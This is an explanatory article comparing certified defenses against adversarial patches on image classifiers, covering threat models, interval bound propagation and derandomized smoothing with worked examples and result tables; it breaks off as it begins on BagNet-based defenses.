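# Certified defenses against adversarial patches: ablation, small receptive fields, masking and interval bounds compared

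## What does a certificate against adversarial patches promise?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of limited size, anywhere in the image, whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to make the classifier choose the wrong label. In the physical world, it is typically a printed sticker. Most defenses against patches rely on tests in which their designers attack the system and count how often it still gives the right label. A certified defense adds a mathematical proof that, on particular images, no patch up to a stated size can make the label wrong.

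Research on patches began to grow quickly in 2017. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented a printable image that, anywhere in the camera's view and in any scene, makes the classifier ignore the other objects and report a class the attacker chose. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) described an attack that used only black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier misread the sign as the attacker intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

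*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to make a patch, which is much like training a network. The attacker pastes a patch onto an image, computes how each of its pixels affects the classifier's output, and changes the pixels to make an error more likely. The attacker repeats this at random positions and rotations until the patch works from many viewpoints.

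An attack that succeeds against a research model may fail against a car on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide signs from four commercial vehicle models whose networks they could not inspect. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, and worked every time in the other two. One likely reason for the failures is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach. Certified defenses assume an attacker who knows much more about the network than these researchers did.

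### The threat model

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do, called a threat model. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) presented the first certified defense against patches, and most later work shares its assumptions. The attacker knows the network, its weights and the defense around it, and chooses the position and content of the patch separately for each image. The patch may cover the object itself, and any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. The attacker cannot tamper with training, and the defender knows an upper bound on the size of the patch.

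The set of images that such an attacker can produce from a clean image x has a short formula. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, wrote it in essentially this form, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, still do:

A(x) = { (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z : p ∈ P, z ∈ [0, 1]^(W×H×C) }

The image has width W, height H and C colour channels, and its pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The grid p has ones inside one square and zeros everywhere else, and P contains one such grid for each place where the square fits. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so (1 − p) ⊙ x keeps the original pixels outside the square, and p ⊙ z fills the square with values the attacker chooses.

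A(x) also includes the clean image, since z may repeat the original pixels. Chiang and colleagues point out that it includes any image with a smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square, too. Larger patches, long thin ones and several patches at once need a different P.

The set A(x) is too large to search by brute force. An n×n patch fits into an m×m image in (m − n + 1)² positions, so a 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions in a 32×32 image. With three colour channels and 256 levels per channel, the patch can be filled in 256⁷⁵, or roughly 10¹⁸⁰, ways at each position. A test can therefore only sample from A(x), and its result depends on how well the tester chooses the samples.

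### Why researchers turned to proofs

Early defenses were heuristics that looked for signs of a patch and cleaned the image before classification. Digital Watermarking computes how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's error and masks regions where that influence is unusually dense. Local Gradient Smoothing finds the sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels that patches tend to contain and dampens the image there.

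Chiang and colleagues first attacked both defenses on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a standard attack that ignored the cleaning step. They roughly reproduced the good results that the defenses' designers had reported. Then they included the cleaning step in the attacker's calculation. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing. Digital Watermarking contains a step with no usable gradient, so when computing gradients they treated that step as if it left the image unchanged. Both defenses collapsed under this attack, even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image.

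| Defense | Attack takes the defense into account? | Accuracy, 42×42 patch | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | no | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | no | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Newer heuristic defenses can still fail. *IAP* (2025) reports an attack that got past all six patch defenses in its tests, using patches prepared beforehand on the classifier. The attack succeeded every time against SAC, which tries to segment the patch and remove it, while the best rival attack succeeded 11.6% of the time.

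Some heuristic defenses hold up fairly well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven defenses for detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Several failed against attacks designed around them, but one called PAD stayed relatively robust, apparently because its large segmentation model makes the attacker's optimization hard. A better optimizer may still defeat it. Heuristics can also score higher than certified defenses against a given attack. With one patch in the scene and a standard attack on the detector YOLOv3, PAD reached an average precision of about 87% for finding people, while the two certified defenses in the comparison reached 68% to 69%. Certified defenses can score lower on this measure, but they rule out every attack in the threat model, including those not yet invented.

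### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

A certificate for an input x with true label y is a proof that the defended classifier D satisfies D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). This guarantee is known as certified recovery. Certified detection is weaker and guarantees only an alarm.

Two percentages summarize a defense's performance on a test set. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage that it labels correctly and for which the defense provably holds against every patch in the threat model.

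| Image | Label without a patch | Does a harmful patch exist? | Did the tester's attack find one? | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | no | no | yes |
| 6 | right | no | no | no |
| 7 | right | yes | no | no |
| 8 | right | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | wrong, and no patch can alter it | – | – | does not count |
| 10 | wrong | – | – | no |

Eight of the ten labels are right, so clean accuracy is 80%. Five of those eight images have a certificate, so certified accuracy is 50%. A perfect attacker would defeat the classifier on images 7 and 8, leaving six correct answers, or 60%. The tester missed the harmful patch for image 7, so would report 70%. Image 6 is safe, but the proof technique is too coarse to show it. Image 9 has a stable but wrong label, so it doesn't count toward any of these accuracies.

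The 60% is the figure that matters for security, but in general nobody can compute it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, because the classifier is right on every certified image under any allowed attack. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern on small photographs with a 5×5 patch, where their certified networks averaged 33.9% clean accuracy, 29.1% under attack (measured on 400 images) and 24.9% certified accuracy. The true worst case should lie between 24.9% and 29.1%.

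The range is often much wider. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied a certified defense to an ordinarily trained network for German traffic signs. It certified 4.8% of the test images, yet 74.6% kept their correct label under actual patches. The second figure is probably too high because the attack targeted the network without the defense. Still, a missing certificate is no evidence that a harmful patch exists.

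Certified accuracy also describes performance on a test set, not on any particular new image. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) certify 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The check requires the true label, which a deployed system lacks, so they treat the percentage as an estimate of robustness in deployment and disclaim any guarantee for individual images there. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those images resemble the test set.

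### How networks gather evidence

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, then slides more filters over each layer's results. The result is a grid of local features, each a list of numbers computed from one region of the image, called the feature's receptive field. In one dimension, if two successive filters are each three cells wide, each output depends on five input cells. If one of the filters is only one cell wide, each output depends on three.

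The last layer converts features into logits, the raw scores for each class, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The softmax function can turn logits into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Ordinary networks average all local features and then compute one set of logits. Computing logits for every feature and then averaging them gives the same result, and also shows what each region contributes. Each contribution is a local vote, meaning the class evidence (a label, a confidence or a logit) that a classifier draws from one region.

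Local votes help explain why a small sticker does so much damage. In the PatchGuard paper, Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with patches that covered 3% of an ImageNet photograph. The network mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked images. Its receptive fields measure 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 input, so the patch could affect most local features. The attack raised the share of wrong local votes from 59.9% to 84.4%. Many of the corrupted votes also had extremely large logits for the wrong class, and in a plain average a few such values can outweigh all the rest. Secure aggregation combines the votes in a way that limits how far a few corrupted ones can move the result.

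A vision transformer instead cuts the image into separate blocks of pixels and combines information across them with an operation called self-attention, so a patch in one corner can affect the representation of any other block. One way to limit this influence is ablation, which means hiding most of an image and classifying only the part that remains, such as one column or one block. The base classifier is the ordinary network that a defense runs on ablated, masked or whole images.

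### Datasets and patch sizes

Three datasets recur in the literature. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers usually resize and crop to 224×224 or 299×299 pixels. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with 3,925 validation images and ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. High scores on ImageNette are weak evidence of how well a defense would do on ImageNet, where the classifier has to choose among a hundred times as many labels. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, mostly animals and vehicles, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels.

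Papers state patch sizes sometimes in pixels and sometimes as a share of the image. The usual sizes convert as follows.

| Patch | Image | Share of pixels | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 0.4% | 961 |
| 5×5 | 32×32 (CIFAR-10) | 2.4% | 784 |
| 32×32 | 224×224 (ImageNet) | 2.0% | 37,249 |
| 42×42 | 299×299 (ImageNet) | 2.0% | 66,564 |

The two ImageNet rows describe nearly the same threat at different resolutions. Some defenses enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 192×192 or 224×224 before classifying them, but the patch grows with the image and still covers the same share of it.

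### Four kinds of certified defense

Chiang and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which lets every pixel under a possible patch range from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the network's output. Derandomized smoothing classifies many ablated copies of the image, each showing a single column or block, and returns the label with the most votes. Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert use networks with small receptive fields, so that a patch can reach only a few local votes, and combine the votes in a way that limits the effect of the corrupted ones. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with one mask and then with two, drawn from a set in which at least one mask hides the whole patch, and compares the labels a base classifier gives to the masked images. The base classifier can be of any design.

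All of these certificates are deterministic, so if the proof succeeds, the guarantee holds with certainty. Most randomized smoothing defenses, which address other kinds of attack, give guarantees that hold only with high probability, because they classify a random sample of noisy or ablated copies and estimate how often each label would win. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, show why patches allow an exact count. An earlier defense against scattered pixel changes kept 45 of the 784 pixels in a small image of a digit, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 positions for a retained column and 1,024 for a retained block, if blocks may wrap around the edges, so a computer can classify the ablated copy for every position.

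## How do interval bounds certify a network, and why did they stop at small images?

Interval bound propagation runs a network on ranges of values instead of single values. Matthew Mirman, Sven Gowal and their co-authors introduced the technique in 2018 to certify networks against small changes to every pixel, and Chiang and colleagues adapted it to patches.

### From pixel ranges to a certificate

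For one possible position of the patch, every pixel inside the patch gets a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Every pixel outside keeps its original value, so its two bounds are equal. At this stage the bounds are exact, because they allow every change the attacker can make at that position and no others.

Most layers of a convolutional network are linear, meaning that they multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add constants b. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a layer's inputs, the bounds on its outputs are

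c = (l + u)/2,  r = (u − l)/2

l′ = Wc + b − |W|r

u′ = Wc + b + |W|r

Here c is the midpoint of each range and r is half its width. The matrix |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The formula uses |W| because lowering an input with a negative weight raises the output, so the half-widths add instead of cancelling.

The activation function between linear layers is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger input to ReLU never gives a smaller output, so the new bounds are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

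The last layer yields bounds on every logit. For the true class y and a rival class k, the worst case at position P pairs the lowest possible logit for y with the highest possible logit for k. Chiang and colleagues take the smallest such margin over all positions:

m_k = min over P of [ l_y(P) − u_k(P) ]

If m_k is above zero for every rival, no patch in any position can change the label, and the image has its certificate.

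The defense has to calculate interval bounds separately for each patch position. Every pixel lies under some possible patch, so a single set of pixel ranges covering all positions would run from 0 to 1 everywhere. Those ranges would include every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all images the same label.

### Why the bounds loosen

A tiny network shows where the method loses precision. Its input has two pixels, p and q. The patch covers p, while q stays at 0.5. Each layer has two neurons, and ReLU follows both hidden layers.

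| Layer | Neuron | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | h₁ = p + q | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| First hidden | h₂ = p + 2q | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Second hidden | g₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 (0 to 2 after ReLU) |
| Second hidden | g₂ = 2h₂ − h₁ | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Logits | true class = 2g₂ − g₁ | 3 to 4 | −1 to 7 |
| Logits | rival class = 2g₁ − g₂ | −1.5 to −0.5 | −3.5 to 3.5 |

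The first layer's bounds are exact. In the second layer, the lower bound on g₁ combines the lowest h₁, which requires p = 0, with the highest h₂, which requires p = 1, but p cannot be both at once. The method keeps a range for each neuron but no record of how the neurons vary together, so its bounds include combinations that cannot occur. The true ranges stay one unit wide, while the calculated ones grow from one unit to three and then to seven or eight.

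The true class wins by 4.5 whatever the value of p, but the interval calculation gives a worst-case margin of −1 − 3.5 = −4.5, so the certificate fails.

Linear bound propagation is a related method that gives tighter bounds. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input pixels, so in the example it would give g₁ = p and g₂ = p + 1.5 and certify the image. But it also loses precision at any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, because it has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between two straight lines.

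Even these tighter bounds often fail. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, let the attacker change any single pixel, which amounts to a 1×1 patch. They tested existing networks on 100 images each. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an exact but much slower verifier had proved 61 images safe, but linear bounds alone proved none of them. The same bounds proved 94 of 97 safe images for a fully connected network (where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their calculation covers all pixel positions at once. Bounding each position separately should give better results but would take much more computation.

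### Training on the bound

Ordinary training optimizes for correct labels and does nothing to keep the intervals narrow, so Chiang and colleagues train the network on the bounds. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, falls as the true class's logit rises above the others. They replace the logits in that loss with worst-case values, using zero for the true class and −m_k for each rival class k, where m_k is the worst-case margin over that class. The loss is then low only if every worst-case margin is well above zero, so training moves the weights towards values that make the proof succeed.

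This kind of training is unstable, so it starts with ranges of zero width under the patch and widens them gradually, over the first 61 of 100 passes through the training data on MNIST and the first 121 of 200 on CIFAR-10. The method also bounds the difference between two logits directly in the last layer, because subtracting separate bounds would give a looser result whenever the same feature raises both logits.

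Training takes a lot of compute because a 5×5 patch has 576 possible positions even in a 28×28 MNIST image, and each position needs its own set of bounds at every training step.

Chiang and colleagues tried three ways to cut the cost:

- Random-patch training computes bounds for only a few randomly chosen positions at each step.
- Guided-patch training uses a second network, a U-net, to predict the margin at every position. At most one position per class can set the worst-case margins, so the method picks one promising position for each class.
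- Bound pooling starts with all positions but merges the ranges of neighbouring ones after an early layer, keeping the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound.

Training on fewer patch positions doesn't weaken the final proof, because certifying a test image still requires checking every position. It only makes that check more likely to fail. The results below for 5×5 patches on MNIST are averages over three small networks.

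| Positions used in each training step | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 92.0% | 60.4% | 33.6 |
| 10, chosen with the U-net | 95.0% | 53.1% | 2.6 |
| 10, random | 95.6% | 49.6% | under 0.5 |
| 1, random | 96.9% | 24.1% | under 0.5 |

Training on ten random patch positions keeps most of the certified accuracy of training on all of them, in a small fraction of the time. Bound pooling, which merges the bounds of neighbouring positions, was a worse trade-off. On one of the three networks, pooling over 4×4 blocks cut training time by a little over a third but lowered certified accuracy from 59.7% to 38.3%.

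Training on fewer positions also made a bigger network practical. On CIFAR-10, a network with five wide convolutional layers, trained on 20 random positions per step, beat all the smaller networks trained on every position. Training the bigger network on every position would have taken almost 15 days, and Chiang and colleagues did not attempt it.

### Against derandomized smoothing

Even with random positions, the large CIFAR-10 network took 15.4 GPU hours to train, while Levine and Feizi trained their base classifier for derandomized smoothing in 2.5 hours on the same model of GPU. The large network's certified accuracy was also lower, at 30.3% against 57.6% for derandomized smoothing.

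For MNIST, Levine and Feizi report 8.4 GPU hours for interval bounds and 1.0 for their own method. The gap is probably wider, because the 8.4 looks like elapsed time rather than GPU hours. Chiang and colleagues ran the interval-bound training on four GPUs, and the detailed timings in their appendix average 33.6 GPU hours, exactly four times 8.4.

MNIST is the one dataset in this comparison where interval bounds are still ahead. Against a 5×5 patch, they certify 60.4% of test images and derandomized smoothing certifies 52.4%, although derandomized smoothing has higher clean accuracy (96.5% against 92.0%). The best interval-bound network certified 62.0% against a 5×5 patch and 91.6% against a 2×2 patch. Interval bounds may lead on MNIST partly because ablation works poorly on digits. Levine and Feizi note that the retained part of an MNIST image is often entirely black and gives the classifier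 no information, whereas a strip of a natural photograph always contains some. Interval bounds apply to a network that takes the whole digit as input.

### What the network has to look like

Interval bounds can be computed for any network made of linear layers and activation functions that never decrease, so they do not require a small receptive field. The network behind the 62.0% result on MNIST, for example, is fully connected, so the patch can influence every neuron.

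In practice the network has to be small. Each layer can widen the intervals, as in the example, and also spreads them to more neurons. A 3×3 filter turns a 5×5 block of uncertain values into a 7×7 block, and the next filter makes it 9×9. Training can limit the widening, but this lowers clean accuracy. The large CIFAR-10 network, with 17 million parameters, has a design that can reach about 89%, but it reached 47.8% when trained on the bounds. ImageNet would add a deeper network, many more classes and far more patch positions, and Chiang and colleagues judged their defense "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

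### Bound propagation since 2024

Interval bounds are still widely used, mostly against attacks other than patches. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places them at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training certifiable networks. Much of this research concerns attackers who may alter every pixel slightly, which is the case for which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines its bounds. No defense from 2024 to 2026 appears to have revived interval bounds for certifying images against a patch in any position.

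The nearest attempt is PREMAP2, which Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, applied to patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels on 32×32 images. It uses linear bounds on small networks that have had ordinary training. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by whether one neuron's input is positive or negative and bounds each case separately. The split removes the imprecision at that neuron's ReLU.

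PREMAP2 gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate. For a patch in one given position, it looks for a set of patch contents that provably keep the label, and by default it stops once the set covers an estimated 90% of all label-preserving contents. An attacker needs only one harmful patch, which could lie outside the set. On traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached its target within ten minutes in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one. The convolutional cases took 204 seconds on average. At that rate, checking all 784 positions of a 5×5 patch would take about 44 hours per image.

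Another line of work deals with attackers who change a few scattered pixels. Chiang and colleagues had also sketched a method for this case, in which each first-layer neuron's bounds allow only for the k pixels that could affect it most. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen generalized that bound to colour images and used it in an exact verifier, making the verifier about three times as fast on average. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) went further by splitting hard cases according to which pixels the attacker changes. For five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, in an average of 75 and 151 seconds respectively. The images were again small, from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

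General-purpose verifiers are now tested on much larger networks. The benchmarks in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. A patch in a fixed position can be given to these tools as a range of values for each pixel. But the competition allows six hours for 18 VGG16 problems, or 20 minutes each. If every position took that long, checking all 37,249 positions of a 32×32 patch would take a verifier more than 16 months per image.

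Recent patch defenses use methods other than interval bounds. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues listed interval bounds among the methods that restrict the choice of network, and built their traffic-sign defense on double masking.

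## How does derandomized smoothing certify a label by counting votes?

Derandomized smoothing classifies many ablated copies of an image, each showing only part of it, and counts the votes for each label. A patch can change a copy's vote only if it overlaps the part shown, so a large enough lead proves that the patch can't change the winning label. Unlike interval bounds, this method doesn't require tracking the patch's possible effects through every layer of the network.

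### From scattered pixels to columns and blocks

Derandomized smoothing builds on an earlier defense against scattered pixel changes, which Levine and Feizi (2019) described in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. In that defense, a base classifier labels thousands of random views of each image, each with only k pixels visible, and the defense returns the most common label.

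That defense also covers patches, but weakly. A 5×5 patch changes 25 pixels, and the old guarantee has to hold for every set of 25 pixels, including scattered ones. On CIFAR-10 with k = 25, about 46% of the possible views contain at least one changed pixel. The attacker might flip the label of every such view, so a class needs more than 96% of the votes to guarantee it keeps a majority. Levine and Feizi certified 13.3% of images this way. With k = 50, 72% of the views can contain a changed pixel, so no image can be certified.

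The pixels of a patch are adjacent, so retaining adjacent pixels makes it less likely that any of them belong to the patch. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block overlaps it in 25% of positions. The difference is larger on CIFAR-10, where a column four pixels wide contains 128 pixels and overlaps a 5×5 patch in 25% of positions, while 128 random pixels would include part of the patch 97% of the time.

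Levine and Feizi therefore proposed structured ablation, which keeps either one column or one square block. The column version works as follows:

1. Keep a column s pixels wide and hide the rest of the image. A column that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge.
2. Have the base classifier label this view.
3. Repeat for every starting position.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower number in the dataset's list of classes.

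The block version does the same with an s×s block, which can start at any pixel.

The base classifiers were standard networks, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, trained on ablated images. To distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one, Levine and Feizi represent each pixel with six numbers, its three colour values and one minus each of those values. A hidden pixel has six zeros, which no real colour can have. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) showed that this encoding was unnecessary by reproducing the results with hidden pixels set to zero.

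### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose a patch m pixels wide starts at column i, so its last column is i + m − 1. A retained band s pixels wide that starts at column x ends at x + s − 1. The two overlap when x is at least i − s + 1 and at most i + m − 1, which leaves m + s − 1 possible values of x. For every other x, the base classifier receives the same input with or without the patch, so its vote stays the same.

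A block overlaps the patch only if it does so both horizontally and vertically. The number of votes that a patch can touch, Δ, is therefore

Δ = m + s − 1 for columns

Δ = (m + s − 1)² for blocks

In the worst case, all Δ touched votes belonged to the winner and the attacker moves every one of them to the strongest rival. The winner loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. If n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, the image has a certificate when, for every other class k,

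n_c ≥ n_k + 2Δ + t_k

The last term handles ties. It is 1 if class k has a lower index than c, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used columns of width 4 against a 5×5 patch. The patch can affect 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes, so the winner needs a lead of 16. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so cat wins a tie with dog.

| Winner | Strongest rival | Lead | Worst result with a patch | Certificate? |
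|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, 23 votes | dog, 6 | 17 | cat wins 15 to 14 | yes |
| cat, 22 votes | dog, 6 | 16 | 14 each, cat wins the tie | yes |
| dog, 22 votes | cat, 6 | 16 | 14 each, cat wins the tie | no |
| cat, 21 votes | dog, 7 | 14 | dog wins 15 to 13 | no |

For ImageNet, the same calculation uses images 299 pixels wide, columns 25 pixels wide and a patch 42 pixels wide. The patch can affect 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 votes, so the winner needs a lead of 132. If all the remaining votes went to a single rival, the winner would need 216 votes, or 72% of the total.

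This lead is a slightly smaller share of all votes than the lead for CIFAR-10 (44% against 50%). But the base classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes after seeing about 8% of the photograph, and it often fails. On 1,000 test images, Levine and Feizi reached 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy.

With so many classes, a weaker guarantee may still be useful. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends certified recovery to the k highest-ranked labels. Under this guarantee, the true label stays among those k labels whatever the patch contains, but it may not rank first.

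The simplicity of Levine and Feizi's proof is a practical advantage, although a reviewer dismissed both of the paper's theorems as "simple counting arguments". The proof uses only the fact that identical inputs get identical labels, so it holds for any deterministic base classifier, however large, including the vision transformers that Salman and colleagues later used.

### What the common margin overlooks

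The certificate applies one worst case to every patch position, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose 23 columns vote for cat and 9 for dog, with the dog votes at even intervals across the image. Cat's lead of 14 is two short of the requirement. But any 8 neighbouring columns include at least two that already vote for dog, so a patch can switch at most 6 votes from cat to dog. Cat would still win 17 to 15, so the patch can't change the label, even though the method doesn't certify it.

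Checking each patch position separately would certify this image. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) extends this check in a defense called MajorCert, which runs column, row and block smoothing and returns the label that most of them choose. For each patch position, MajorCert finds the labels an attacker could force each of the three to return. It certifies the image if the majority label stays the same in every combination of those labels.

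Against a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, MajorCert certified 57.8% of images, only slightly more than the 57.1% for derandomized smoothing alone in the same tests. Clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. One plausible reason for the small gain in certified accuracy is that neighbouring columns share most of their pixels and tend to produce the same vote, so few images have votes as evenly mixed as in the example.

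### Abstaining and voting for several classes

A base classifier that must always choose a class will choose one even when its input contains no useful information. For example, the all-black columns of an MNIST image give it nearly the same input, so their votes can collect on a single class unrelated to the digit.

Levine and Feizi avoid this with a threshold θ. A view votes for every class whose softmax confidence is at least θ and abstains if no class reaches it. With θ = 0.3, the setting for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a view can vote for up to three classes, because the confidences add up to 1.

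The certificate needs no adjustment because each view still adds either 0 or 1 to any class's count. Changing one view can therefore lower the winner's count by at most one and raise a rival's by at most one.

On MNIST validation images, the threshold raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, using the best column width for each version. On CIFAR-10, where few columns are empty, it raised certified accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.1%.

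Multiple votes are meant for datasets with many classes. If the base classifier often ranks the correct class second or third, that class can still collect a vote from most views and win. For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi chose θ = 0.2, which certified 14.5% of 1,000 validation images. The other three values they tried certified between 12.0% and 13.8%, and differences this small may be partly due to chance. They did not report a result without a threshold, so the benefit of multiple votes on ImageNet is unknown.

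### Exact counting against sampling

To measure the value of counting every view, Levine and Feizi also certified the columns with the usual randomized smoothing method. For each image, they drew 1,000 random views to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the votes with 95% confidence. Exact counting needed 32 views. The figures below are for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 validation images, without the threshold.

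| Column width | Lead needed | Clean accuracy (exact) | Certified accuracy (exact) | Certified accuracy (sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.3% | 50.9% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 12 | 77.1% | 53.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 83.7% | 57.4% | 49.6% |
| 6 | 20 | 87.6% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.3% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| 11 | 30 | 92.2% | 45.9% | 43.3% |

With the best width for each method, exact counting certified 57.4% of images and sampling 50.4%.

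Sampling has two disadvantages. Its estimate of the winner's vote share has a margin of error, so the certificate has to use a lower bound. The standard procedure also assumes that all other votes go to one rival, which avoids estimating a share for every class. With columns of width 4, the winner then needs more than 75% of the votes, or at least 25 of the 32 columns. An exact count can certify a class with only 20 votes if the other 12 are split evenly among four rivals.

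The second disadvantage probably explains most of the gap. With 10,000 samples, the margin of error near 75% is less than one percentage point, while a single column accounts for about three. The same assumption makes abstaining pointless under sampling, because every abstention would count as a vote for the rival.

The figures also show that wider columns raise clean accuracy, because the base classifier sees more of the image. But a patch also touches more of these columns, so the winning label needs a larger lead. At width 11 the vote has to be almost unanimous, yet 45.9% of images pass. At width 13 the required lead would be 34, more than the total number of votes, so certification against a 5×5 patch would be impossible.

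Certified accuracy peaks at width 4, where clean accuracy is about nine points below the 93.0% that Levine and Feizi's earlier study reports for an undefended ResNet-18. This loss is still a common objection to the approach. In their 2026 paper on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues cite it as the reason to build on masking instead.

### Why columns do better than blocks

Columns of width 4 and blocks of width 12 make a fair comparison on CIFAR-10 because a 5×5 patch touches a quarter of the votes in both cases (8 of 32 columns or 256 of 1,024 blocks). The blocks show slightly more of the image, 144 pixels against 128, but with θ = 0.3 columns certified 58.1% of validation images and blocks 55.7%. The gap was wider on MNIST, where the best columns certified 53.2% and the best blocks 44.0%.

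When a reviewer asked why, Levine and Feizi said that on MNIST the base classifier is more accurate on columns than on blocks, even when the columns contain fewer pixels. They speculated that a column shows the classifier more varied parts of the image.

Another of their MNIST experiments offers some evidence that pixels from two places are more informative than the same number from one place. Views made of two separate 4×4 blocks gave a certified accuracy of 43.4%, almost the same as the best single block, which was 8×8 and showed twice as many pixels. The patch could touch a similar share of the votes in both cases, roughly 16% with two blocks and 18% with one.

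Combining separate regions in one view can also lower certified accuracy, because the patch has more chances to hit one of them. On MNIST, the best certified accuracy fell from 53.2% to 39.2% when each view contained two separate columns instead of one.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the explanation less well. Blocks had higher clean accuracy than columns, 86.7% against 84.0%, so the correct class won the vote less often with columns, but it more often won by a margin large enough for a certificate.

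Levine and Feizi tried only columns on ImageNet, where block smoothing would take 89,401 views per image. Salman and colleagues later tested blocks on 224×224 ImageNet photographs, using faster transformer classifiers and skipping most positions. With the best settings they found, blocks certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images than columns on their largest transformer. Blocks did not beat columns even when they used all 50,176 positions. The advantage of columns depends on the patch being compact, since a wide, flat patch of the same area would touch many more columns.

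## How do Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert limit what a patch can do?

Derandomized smoothing hides most of the image before each vote, so it has to run its base classifier once for every view. Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert pass the whole image once through a network with small receptive fields. This yields hundreds of local votes, and a patch can affect only those whose receptive fields it overlaps. The three defenses differ in how they aggregate the votes.

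### BagNet

All three defenses use BagNet or a closely related network. Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet to make a network's decisions easier to explain, not to defend against patches (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, 2019). They started from ResNet-50, whose receptive fields measure 483×483 pixels, and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters.

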